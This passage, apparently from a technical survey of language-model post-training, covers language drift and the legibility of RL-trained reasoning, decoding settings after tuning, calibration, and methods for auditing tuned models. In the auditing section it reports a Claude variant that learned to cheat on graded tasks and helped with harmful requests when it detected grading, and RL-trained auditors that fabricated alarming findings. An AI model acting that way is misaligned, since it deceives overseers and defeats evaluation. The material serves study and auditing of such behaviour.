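According to the third theorem, the one most relevant to the penalty, loosening any limit on language drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't restrain language drift without harming performance, and that making reasoning easier to monitor may therefore make models less capable.

The size of that cost cannot be determined from the theorem, and it can be tiny. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A policy can copy their reasoning exactly and change only how often the correct answer follows.

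| Correct answers | 80% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language drift (nats) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.34 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds another 0.46 nats of drift. The drift goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, as the theorem requires, even though the reasoning text never changes. If drift were limited to 1.34 nats, this policy would get one answer in 10,000 wrong.

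Sullivan and Koller recognise that a change in the answers alone satisfies the theorem, but they still count this as language drift. They argue that if a model used typical human reasoning but gave correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, it would be pairing wrong arguments with right conclusions, so the words would no longer have their original meaning. This is a fair objection to copying typical human reasoning, but the model could instead learn to write the clear, correct arguments that a few experts write. Sullivan and Koller's definition would also count this as drift because such arguments are rare in human text, even though people could read them easily.

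The paper has no experiment on the third theorem. As support, it cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixing improved readability but lowered performance. This is one case, and Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be language drift as they define it.

### The legibility experiment

In their experiments, Sullivan and Koller tested a narrower hypothesis, that unusual language appears when a model has to learn something new rather than use its existing abilities better. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each model, they ran both SFT on human-written solutions and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has no KL penalty, with five random seeds each.

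The legibility test used reasoning cut at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models read each cut version without seeing the question and guessed the answer that the trained model would give. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model trained with the same method. The legibility rows in the table give the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, and negative values mean that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

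| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Qwen had much less to learn than Llama and Gemma. Before training, it often solved the problem and then went on to invent new questions, so the checker read a later answer instead. If either the first or the last answer counts, Qwen was already right about 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Learning to stop accounts for roughly two thirds of Qwen's improvement. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only model that had little to learn, and it also differs from the others in family, size and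 accuracy.

The RLVR models' answers did depend on their reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell by 0.59 to 0.69 for Llama and by 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen. The changes in language were mild compared with the GPT-5 fragments. In one example, the Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23", and in another it confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog.

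It is hard to tell from the comparison with SFT how much RLVR itself changed the language. SFT trained the models to imitate clear human solutions to the same kind of problem, so part of the gap may come from SFT making the reasoning more legible. Scoring the legibility of the starting models would separate the two effects.

Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each RLVR run drifts in its own direction, because the reasoning from the Llama and Gemma RLVR runs was harder for sibling runs to follow than the reasoning from the SFT runs. But reasoning that is hard for every reader would give the same result. The SFT runs also imitated a shared set of solutions, which could have made their reasoning easier for sibling runs to follow.

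A comparison of RLVR runs with and without a penalty would help in choosing β, but it is missing. Runs at different rollout temperatures also need to be compared, since the searches for the best settings covered only 0.3 and 0.5. Sampling at such low temperatures favours the phrasing that is already most common, which may have contributed to the RLVR models' repetitive style.

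## Choosing decoding settings for the finished model

After training, an operator has to choose a temperature and a cutoff such as top-p. Tuning usually concentrates next-token probability on fewer tokens, so settings that suited the starting model can have a very different effect on the tuned one. If the operator keeps the old settings, changes in the text may come partly from the decoder.

### The same settings before and after tuning

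Suppose a base model and its tuned descendant choose between the same four tokens.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (T = 1) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.009, 0.001 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.9995, 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.000001 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.35, 0.29, 0.22, 0.14 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | all four tokens remain | one token remains |

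A top-p of 0.95 has no effect on the base model here. In the tuned model, the first token holds 97% of the probability, so the same cutoff removes the other three and decoding becomes greedy. If every position in a 100-token answer had this distribution, top-p sampling would always return the same answer, which unmodified sampling would return only about 5% of the time. The operator would have to set top-p above 0.97 to keep even the second token.

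At a temperature of 1.5, the tuned model's first token still has a probability of 89%, so repeating the prompt produces little more variety. Lowering that probability to the base model's 40% would take a temperature of about 7.3. But even at 1.5, the chance of drawing some other token rises from 3% to 11%, compared with a rise from 60% to 65% in the base model. If the first token is the only correct one, as it might be in a sum, the error rate almost quadruples. Raising the temperature of a tuned model can therefore reduce accuracy a lot while adding little variety.

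The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p also affects the output. With a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95, applying temperature first keeps two of the tuned model's tokens. Applying top-p first keeps only one, so the temperature has no effect. Two programs with identical settings can therefore produce different text.

### Why high temperatures break text

A real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of other tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given position. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, each with a probability of one in a billion under the base model and one in a trillion under the tuned model. The table shows the chance that the decoder picks one of them.

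| Temperature | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.25% | 6.1% | 62% |
| Tuned model | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.09% | 7.4% |

At a temperature of 1.2, the base model has a 22% chance of producing at least one such token in 100. At 1.5, it is almost certain to produce one.

The tuned model does better here only because its wrong tokens are less probable. The sharp peak on its first token gives no protection. If each wrong token kept the base model's probability of one in a billion, the tuned model would pick a wrong token 72% of the time at a temperature of 2, more often than the base model does. Whether a tuned model tolerates high temperatures therefore depends on how far training has suppressed the wrong tokens, and its usual output reveals little about that.

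*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result. At high temperatures, the smaller the share of possible text that is acceptable, the lower the limit on both the quality of a model's output and its coverage of acceptable answers. Using a strong model, the paper estimates how many tokens are plausible at a typical position. The share of the vocabulary that held 90% of the probability was 0.03% on programming contest problems and 3.9% on stories. A high temperature should therefore damage code sooner than fiction.

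### Min-p

Min-p sampling was designed for high temperatures. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. At a temperature of 2, the base model's most probable token in the example has a probability of 12%, so a min-p of 0.1 removes every token below 1.2%. This keeps the four sensible tokens and removes all 100,000 wrong ones. Top-p does much worse if the software applies it after the temperature. The four sensible tokens have a combined probability of only 38% at this temperature, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps about 92% of the wrong tokens to reach 95%.

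Min-p doesn't restore variety that training has removed. At a temperature of 1, a min-p of 0.1 leaves only one candidate token to sample from the tuned model, just as top-p does.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p in 2024 and reported that it gave better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the evidence in 2025 and disputed this. They argued that the human evaluation had left out some of the data and did not support the claim once they corrected the statistics. They also found that min-p's advantage on benchmarks largely disappeared when they tried the same number of settings for every method. The arithmetic above shows that min-p can remove a long tail, but an operator can often avoid creating that tail by lowering the temperature.

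### Does temperature restore variety?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) makes the most direct comparison across training stages, using short stories written from Reddit prompts. Each model wrote two stories for each of 44 prompts that also had human-written stories of 200 to 300 words. A judge read a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate with the more similar narrative. A model's *self-similarity* is how often the judge, given one of its stories as the reference, chose its other story over one from a different writer. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%.

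To test decoding settings, Thennal D K and Hatzel used text from people and from three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tried five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0. With top-p at 0.9, the SFT model's self-similarity fell from 99.2% at the lowest temperature to 76.9% at the highest, while the scores of the DPO and reinforcement learning models hardly changed. Top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three models.

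This result fits the token example, in which temperatures between 0.5 and 1 change the base model's probabilities much more than the tuned model's. The experiment shows that the two later models had little variety for a low temperature to remove. The highest temperature tested was 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so the experiment does not show what happens at higher temperatures.

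The measure may also explain part of the contrast. The DPO and reinforcement learning models wrote similar stories, and each served as a competitor to the other. If two models had identical output distributions, the judge would choose between them at random, however varied their stories were. A real gain in variety could therefore leave that part of the score unchanged. The judge was a small model that agreed with people on 77% of 100 sampled comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 86%. The experiment also has no pretrained baseline, because the base model could not write coherent stories within the word limit.

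Even at a temperature of 1, the judge rarely rated the SFT model's stories as closer to a human story than to another model's. A larger comparison of ten models and human writers used a different automatic judge. Most models scored between 80% and 90% for self-similarity, while the human writers scored 30.8%. The SFT model scored lowest among the models, at 62.6%. Lowering the temperature narrows the SFT model's range, but even its full range was much narrower than that of a group of people.

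Verine and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2 on 165 programming contest problems. Some were ordinary chat models, and others had been trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based on running the code. The study measured the quality of a model's output, called *precision*, as the share of single attempts that were correct. It measured the model's coverage of the good answers, called *recall*, as the extra share of problems solved when the model had 100 attempts.

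Lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall in almost every case. Raising it barely improved recall, and recall fell as the temperature rose further. Results on story writing were similar. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model trained by running its code, whose precision did not change with temperature. This would be expected if training had already removed most of the errors that a lower temperature avoids.

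The recall measure for code makes a low temperature look more harmful than it is. Suppose a lower temperature raises single-attempt accuracy from 20% to 30%, while the model still solves 50% of problems within 100 attempts. Recall, the gap between these two rates, falls from 30 points to 20, although the model solves as many problems as before within 100 attempts. The total number of problems solved is a better measure for an operator who plans to draw many samples.

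Verine and colleagues conclude that variety has to come from training, after which the operator can lower the temperature to recover quality. They tested this with modified SFT losses, one of which multiplies each token's contribution by its current probability raised to the power −0.4. A token with a probability of 1% then counts about six times as much as one with 90%. On simple programming problems, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained this way had a precision of 21% and a recall of 50% at a temperature of 1. With ordinary training, the same model's highest recall was 47%, at a temperature of 1.6 and a precision of 20%.

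Higher recall can come with much lower precision. With another of the new losses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's recall on stories rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but its precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. Training with the new losses was also sometimes less stable than ordinary training. Soft Preference Learning takes the same overall approach, but these experiments changed only supervised training.

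### Does tuning make a model tolerate high temperatures?

It can, at least for behaviour that the training data covers. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, studied models that slip into English or another language when they should answer in Korean. They trained two small models on Korean questions, each paired with a preferred answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. They used ORPO, which adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss and uses no reference model. They then asked each model 1,000 questions, three times each, and measured the share of sentences that were at least 90% Korean.

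| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before ORPO | 93.8% | 86.8% | 30.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, after ORPO | 99.9% | 99.95% | 98.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, before ORPO | 96.8% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, after ORPO | 99.96% | 100% | 99.99% |

Lee and colleagues call the untrained versions "Base", but both were released chat models that had already been instruction-tuned. That earlier tuning did not keep OLMo 2 writing in Korean at a temperature of 1.2, so general tuning does not guarantee that a model will tolerate higher temperatures in every use. Testing OLMo 2 at 1.0 would also have given an operator little warning, since raising the temperature by only 0.2 cut the Korean share by more than half.

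Ordinary SFT on the Korean answers did almost as well as ORPO, so the improvement did not depend on learning from preferences. DPO on the same data did much worse. Training on many Korean answers probably made tokens from other languages, which are like the wrong tokens in the tail example, much less likely. The test measured only the language of the text, so it can't show whether the answers at 1.2 still made sense.

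*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing programs that build 3D objects in Blender, a modelling application. Its temperature sweep covered three current commercial models from Google's Gemini 3 family. Each model wrote scripts for 212 objects at temperatures of 0, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with three runs at each setting.

A temperature of 2 was the worst setting in every case. For the largest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, results mostly stayed the same up to 1.5. At 2, the share of scripts that ran and produced an object fell by about 10 percentage points when the prompt was a description and 18 points when it was a set of images. The mid-sized Flash model was about as robust. Flash Lite, the smallest, did best at 0.7, got worse above 1.0, and scored about 17 points lower at 2.0 than at 0.7.

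A program that still runs when sampled at a temperature of 1.5 suggests that these models give wrong tokens very little probability. Gao and colleagues did not test the untuned versions, so the models' tolerance of high temperatures could equally come from their size or pretraining. Tuning can also reduce this tolerance, as PPO did in the first tests of DPO.

### Greedy decoding and repetition

The best-known fault of greedy decoding is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that when GPT-2 repeated a phrase, the probability of another repetition went up. Greedy decoding cannot escape such a loop because it always takes the most probable token.

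Suppose that at the end of a passage, a model assigns a 90% probability to repeating it and 10% to moving on. At a sampling temperature of 1, it goes through the passage 10 times on average before moving on. The average rises to 24 at a temperature of 0.7 and 82 at 0.5. With greedy decoding, the loop continues until the response reaches its length limit. If each repetition makes another more likely, as in GPT-2, the averages are higher.

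Tuned chat models seldom repeat themselves in short answers, but long reasoning gives a loop many more chances to start. In the Blender tests, Flash Lite averaged about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object at temperature 0, compared with about 4,000 at 0.7. One pass through the 212 descriptions cost $20.34 at temperature 0 and $2.47 at 0.7. Gao and colleagues had capped output at 65,536 tokens. If reasoning counts towards that cap, an average of 63,000 means that at most about one run in six used fewer than 50,000 tokens. Most runs must then have continued almost to the limit, as one would expect if they were looping.

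The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such problem. It used less reasoning at temperature 0 than at 1.0, and 69.2% of its scripts from descriptions worked at 0, compared with 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0. Even with 636 scripts per setting, this test could miss a difference of two or three points, but it rules out a large benefit or loss from greedy decoding for that model.

Developers of reasoning models generally advise against very low temperatures. Google advises against going below Gemini 3's default of 1. In 2025, DeepSeek recommended 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 model, partly to prevent endless repetition. The Qwen team recommended 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and told users not to use greedy decoding. These figures differ, so an operator should look up the advice for the exact model. Some commercial services don't let users change the temperature of a reasoning model.

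On short programming tasks, greedy decoding and ordinary sampling can give equally good results. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had models write a program from a description, then a new description from that program, and so on until the program failed its tests or the model had completed ten rounds. Small mistakes can build up over the rounds, so the test should be sensitive to careless sampling. Across 13 models and five runs, the models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, though individual models could still have done better with one method than the other. Fang and colleagues then used greedy decoding because its results are easier to reproduce. Changing the temperature between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly changed the ranking of the models.

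### Repairing calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but preference tuning tends to make them overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed this change.

Raising the temperature can correct simple overconfidence. Suppose a tuned model assigns 90% probability to its chosen answer on two-option questions but is right only 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, or 75%. The model's first choice stays the same, so its accuracy does too. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that a single temperature adjustment largely restored a preference-tuned model's calibration on several sets of questions.

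A single temperature works only if the model is about equally overconfident on every question. If the same model assigns 99% probability to its answers on another topic and is right 99% of the time, a temperature of 2 lowers those probabilities to 91% and makes the model underconfident. Xie and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with *adaptive temperature scaling*, which predicts a separate temperature for each token.

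Raising the temperature can correct exaggerated confidence, but the optimal-policy formula shows that no temperature can reverse a change in which answer is most likely. Suppose the reference model correctly gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the second slightly higher, by 0.2. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the second answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the tuned model gives it 83%. A higher temperature moves both answers closer to 50%, but never makes the first more likely than the second.

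An operator should apply a calibrating temperature only when reading the probabilities of fixed options. A temperature of 2 may give accurate probabilities for A, B, C and D, but it was the worst setting for writing programs in every Gemini test. Calibration on fixed options is also weak evidence about the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "I am fairly sure", because that wording depends on the text the model has learned to write.

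### Settings for different purposes

For tasks with one correct answer, the developer's recommended temperature is the best starting point, especially for a reasoning model. Without one, a temperature between 0 and 0.7 is reasonable for short answers. Lowering the temperature raised single-attempt accuracy for most of the models that Verine and colleagues tested, though the gain may be small or absent after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. The results on EVALOOOP and the larger Gemini models suggest that many current models perform about equally well across this range. The operator should test small reasoning models separately at low temperatures and count tokens as well as correct answers, since a test that recorded only accuracy could have missed the eightfold increase in Flash Lite's cost.

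For open-ended writing, a temperature of 1 with little or no truncation preserves whatever variety the model still has. A top-p of 0.95 is a common default, but it can remove every alternative at positions where a tuned model already has few. Raising the temperature above 1 mainly changes the wording. It may not change a story's plot, because the plot may depend on a few early choices to which the model gives almost all the probability. Verine and colleagues found little or no gain in coverage of stories from higher temperatures, and the DPO model that Slocum and colleagues tested could become incoherent at 1.4.

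An operator of an open model can also use an earlier version. The SFT version of OLMo 3 wrote the most varied stories of the three versions, although an SFT model may follow instructions less well. Asking the model for variety also helps, but only to a limited extent. When Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the previous stories and asked for one as different as possible, self-similarity fell, but most models' stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human ones.

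Picking the best of many samples requires the samples to vary, so greedy decoding is useless for it. Suppose the correct answer to a problem begins with the tuned model's second token from the first example, and the model always finishes correctly once it chooses that token.

| Setting | One sample is correct | At least one of 100 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or T = 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
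| T = 0.5 | 0.04% | 4% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.4% | 32% |
| T = 1 | 2% | 87% |
| T = 1.5 | 6.7% | 99.9% |

Every setting looks like a failure in the single-sample column, but the settings differ greatly in the last column. In practice, a temperature of 1.5 would also introduce errors later in the answer, so the best temperature is probably lower than this table suggests. The best temperature also depends on the number of samples, because an operator who draws 100 can accept a lower success rate per sample than one who draws four.

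The Blender tests show how much resampling can help when a program can identify failures. For nine models, Gao and colleagues recorded whether a new attempt at the same prompt fixed a failed script or whether the model first had to see the error message. A new attempt was enough in about half of roughly 1,000 failures. The error message helped fix most of the others, and about a tenth were still broken after three total attempts. The models wrote these scripts at temperature 0.7 where the service allowed it. At temperature 0, a second attempt would usually have produced almost the same script and the same error.

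If a reward model selects among the samples, extra variety also gives it more chances to pick a response that exploits its errors. In the A/B/C example at β = 1, the exploit C makes up 12% of the tuned model's responses, so 87% of 16-sample batches contain at least one C, which the reward model will choose. An operator using a reward model this way should limit the number of samples or add a second, independent check before raising the temperature.

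## Testing how far a tuned model has moved

To measure how much a model has changed, an auditor chooses a baseline model, a fixed set of prompts, decoding settings, and measures, then runs both models at those settings and compares their measured responses prompt by prompt. Making these choices before reading any output removes the temptation to report only the prompts and measures that show the largest change.

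### Choosing the baseline and the prompts

An audit of preference tuning should use the SFT model that the tuning started from as its baseline, while an audit of an upgrade should use the release that users have now. The baseline and the model being tested should get the same system prompt and run at the same numerical precision. It also helps to compare two independent sets of samples from the baseline. Any difference between them is sampling noise, and the difference between the two models has to exceed that noise to count as a real change.

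Some test prompts should resemble the training data without being part of it, and others should come from different tasks, languages and formats, because training can change behaviour well outside the subject it covers. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of sycophancy and deception.

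Some changes appear only under particular conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment at Anthropic by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. An auditor should therefore test sensitive requests both with and without signs of grading.

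### Separating training from decoding

Suppose two models answer only "yes" or "no" when users state something false and ask whether it is true. On a tenth of the prompts, both say "yes" 90% of the time. On the rest, the baseline says "yes" 40% of the time and the tuned model 45%. The table shows how often each model agrees with the user.

| | Greedy | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 45% |
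| Tuned model | 10% | 49.5% |

When an operator replaces the baseline at temperature 1 with the tuned model under greedy decoding, agreement falls from 45% to 10%. The change in decoding causes this fall, because greedy decoding outputs "no" for every prompt where "yes" has a probability below one half. Training made flattery slightly more common at temperature 1 and had no effect on it under greedy decoding, but an operator who sees only the combined change may credit training with the fall.

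Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a change. If training had raised the 40% to 51%, agreement would have risen by about 10 percentage points at temperature 1, but from 10% to 100% under greedy decoding.

An audit needs all four cells, plus the settings each model uses in the product. The temperature-1 column, without truncation, is the best guide to what training changed, because its outputs are sampled from the model's own probabilities. When the effect of training differs between columns, an average over settings would not describe the effect in any of them.

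### KL in both directions

The auditor can use the estimators described earlier to measure reverse KL on text from the tuned model and forward KL on text from the baseline. The table shows the divergence, in nats, when training changes the probability of one response and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

| Change in the response's probability | KL on the tuned model's text | KL on the baseline's text |
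|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| From 1% to one in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |

New behaviour appears mainly in the first figure and lost behaviour in the second, so an audit should report both. Neither figure measures whether a change is good or bad, so replacing "Sure" with "Certainly" at the start of every answer could produce a larger KL than occasionally giving dangerous instructions.

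A small average KL can also hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose the KL is 0.02 nats on 990 prompts and 8 nats on the other 10. The average is about 0.1 nats, which could also result from a slight change on every prompt. But 6.9 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 responses into one that occurs in 999 of 1,000, so the model could have reversed its behaviour on those 10 prompts.

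The auditor should look at the KL for each prompt and read the responses where it is highest. This reveals a change only if the test set includes prompts that trigger it. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the change, a random set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none, so an audit also needs prompts that target suspected problems.

### Counting changed tokens

An older measure counts the positions at which tuning changed the model's top-ranked token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) generated an answer from a tuned model with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

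*Nudging* (2024) summarises the finding as a significant shift at only a small set of positions. It also compared Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo models with their tuned versions and found that the two disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same three categories to compare training methods and found that GRPO changed the base model's distribution much less than SFT did. A substantial part of the SFT shift seemed to concern content and presentation as well as reasoning.

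Token ranks can understate or overstate how far a model has moved. If training raises the top token's probability from 51% to 99% and lowers its only rival's from 49% to 1%, the position counts as unshifted, even though the KL is 0.62 nats and most of the variety is gone. A position with four tokens at 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% counts as shifted if training swaps the first and last probabilities, a change with a KL of under 0.002 nats. The method also follows only the tuned model's greedy answer, so it doesn't measure shifts in other answers the model might write.

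Even an accurate count does not show which changes matter. To find out, researchers can have the two models write different parts of the same response, as the Qwen Pilot Team did with single tokens. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) applies this idea to agents that search for information before answering. It divides an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tried all 16 ways of assigning these roles to the trained model and its starting model, without retraining either.

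Each role's share of the improvement is its *Shapley value*, the average gain from switching that role to the trained model, across every order in which the roles could be switched. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. For the smaller base models, much of the gain depended on using the trained model for both reasoning and deciding, so testing one role at a time would have missed it.

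### Variety within and across prompts

Entropy takes the least computation of any measure of variety, because the model's probabilities are enough to estimate it. But it counts differences in wording as variety even when the story is the same. A model that picks evenly among 100 paraphrases of one story has an entropy of 4.6 nats, while one that picks evenly between two completely different stories has an entropy of 0.7 nats. Entropy can also stay the same while the content changes, as it nearly did in the A/B/C example.

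Other measures work on the text itself. *Distinct n-grams* counts the different sequences of n words in a set of responses, so rewording also counts as variety. *Embedding similarity* uses a second model to turn each response into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It depends less on wording, but two sentences can score as similar even when one contradicts the other.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, applied such measures to successive stages of training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and then trained the resulting SFT model with PPO at β = 0.05. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model, to check whether this selection alone reduced variety.

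One study sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. It measured variety within a prompt by comparing the 16 summaries of each post and averaging over posts. It measured variety across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. A model that summarizes a given post the same way every time, but writes very differently about different posts, would score low on the first measure and high on the second.

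PPO greatly reduced variety among responses to the same prompt, as measured by distinct n-grams (corrected for length) and by embeddings. It also reduced variety across prompts, but much less. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. On the first two measures, best-of-16 had about the same variety across prompts as the SFT model, or more, so the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's reduction there. Kirk and colleagues did not report best-of-16 results for variety within a prompt, where PPO's reduction was largest.

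OPT models of five sizes showed the same trends. But in early tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in output diversity. They suspected that the measures work better on short outputs, and noted that preference-tuned models tend to write longer responses, which affects most diversity scores.

The tuned models also did better on unfamiliar prompts, a gain that an audit measuring only variety would not show. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO beat SFT on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on, and best-of-16 beat both. All three lost a similar amount of quality from posts to news. On instructions, PPO did best, and it held up much better than SFT on multi-step requests unlike those in training.

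Kirk and colleagues trained summarization models at β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. As β increased, outputs for the same prompt became less varied and generally worse in quality, although one would expect a larger β to preserve more of the SFT model's variety.

The optimal policy approaches the SFT model as β grows, so it cannot explain this result. Each run had only 750 PPO steps and may have ended far from the optimum, and a large β also amplifies the sampling noise in the penalty. The plots show quality and variety at each β but not the KL, so we can't tell from them whether the larger penalties kept the models closer to the reference. The error bars on within-prompt variety show how much it differed between posts, not between repeated training runs. The sweep is good evidence that raising β does not reliably restore variety, but weak evidence that raising β generally reduces variety.

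### Later comparisons of training stages

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs. It reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so an auditor cannot infer one from the other.

The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a study of whether repeated samples from a model can stand in for a population of different people. The study compared ten open models on two tasks, associating words with colours and judging how similar concepts are. The aligned models showed less diversity, so their answers would make a simulated survey look more unanimous than a real one.

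A tuned model can seem more or less varied than the model it came from, depending on whether the auditor counts bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only the differences among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than SFT or base models, even though ordinary measures often showed less. Suppose an SFT model writes 12 different programs in 16 attempts, of which 4 work, while the model tuned from it writes 6 different programs that all work. The tuned model has less variety overall but gives the user more working programs to choose from. The result depends on the threshold, so an auditor should report variety both with and without it.

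### Skills, calibration and named behaviours

A skill benchmark's overall score can hide changes because gains and losses cancel. If a model scores 70% before and after tuning, it may have answered the same questions correctly both times, or it may now miss a tenth of those questions and correctly answer an equal number that it missed before. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened. The auditor should also test skills that the training did not target, since the SQL training described earlier lowered mathematics scores.

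Calibration needs a separate check for each topic, because overconfidence on one topic and underconfidence on another can cancel out in the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The auditor can count how often a behaviour such as refusal or flattery occurs, but the count is useful only if the prompts are grouped by what the model should do. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. If refusals fall from 95% to 80% on the harmful half and rise from 5% to 20% on the harmless half, the overall rate stays at 50% even though the model has become worse on both.

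These rates cover only behaviours that someone thought to test, so developers also use language models as auditors to question the tuned model and search for unexpected behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained such auditors on target models with hidden instructions in their system prompts. With the first reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

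The study's best auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. An operator who uses an automated auditor should also run it on the baseline, without telling it which model is which. If it reports a problem equally often in both models, that isn't evidence that tuning caused it.

### How a behaviour can spread without a reward

After finding a change, the auditor may want to know what in training caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a December 2026 post by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers test claims that they now debate mostly in qualitative terms. Apollo Research hopes that identifying the pressures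 behind misaligned traits will let developers address the cause.

A related paper from the month before shows how such an account can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response y a trait score s(y), such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if not. Let ω(y) be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, so the change in the average trait is

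ΔT = E[ω · s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive when the responses that gained probability had more of the trait than average. It is one of the two terms in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The other term accounts for changes in the score of a given response during training, which can happen when the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activations.

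Suppose a model follows a user's hint in 40% of its responses. Those responses are correct 70% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so 58% of all responses are correct. If a training step multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.1, it must multiply the probability of every incorrect one by 0.862 to keep the total at 1. Hint-following then rises to 0.28 × 1.1 + 0.12 × 0.862 = 41.1%. It rises even though only correctness is rewarded, because responses that follow the hint are correct more often.

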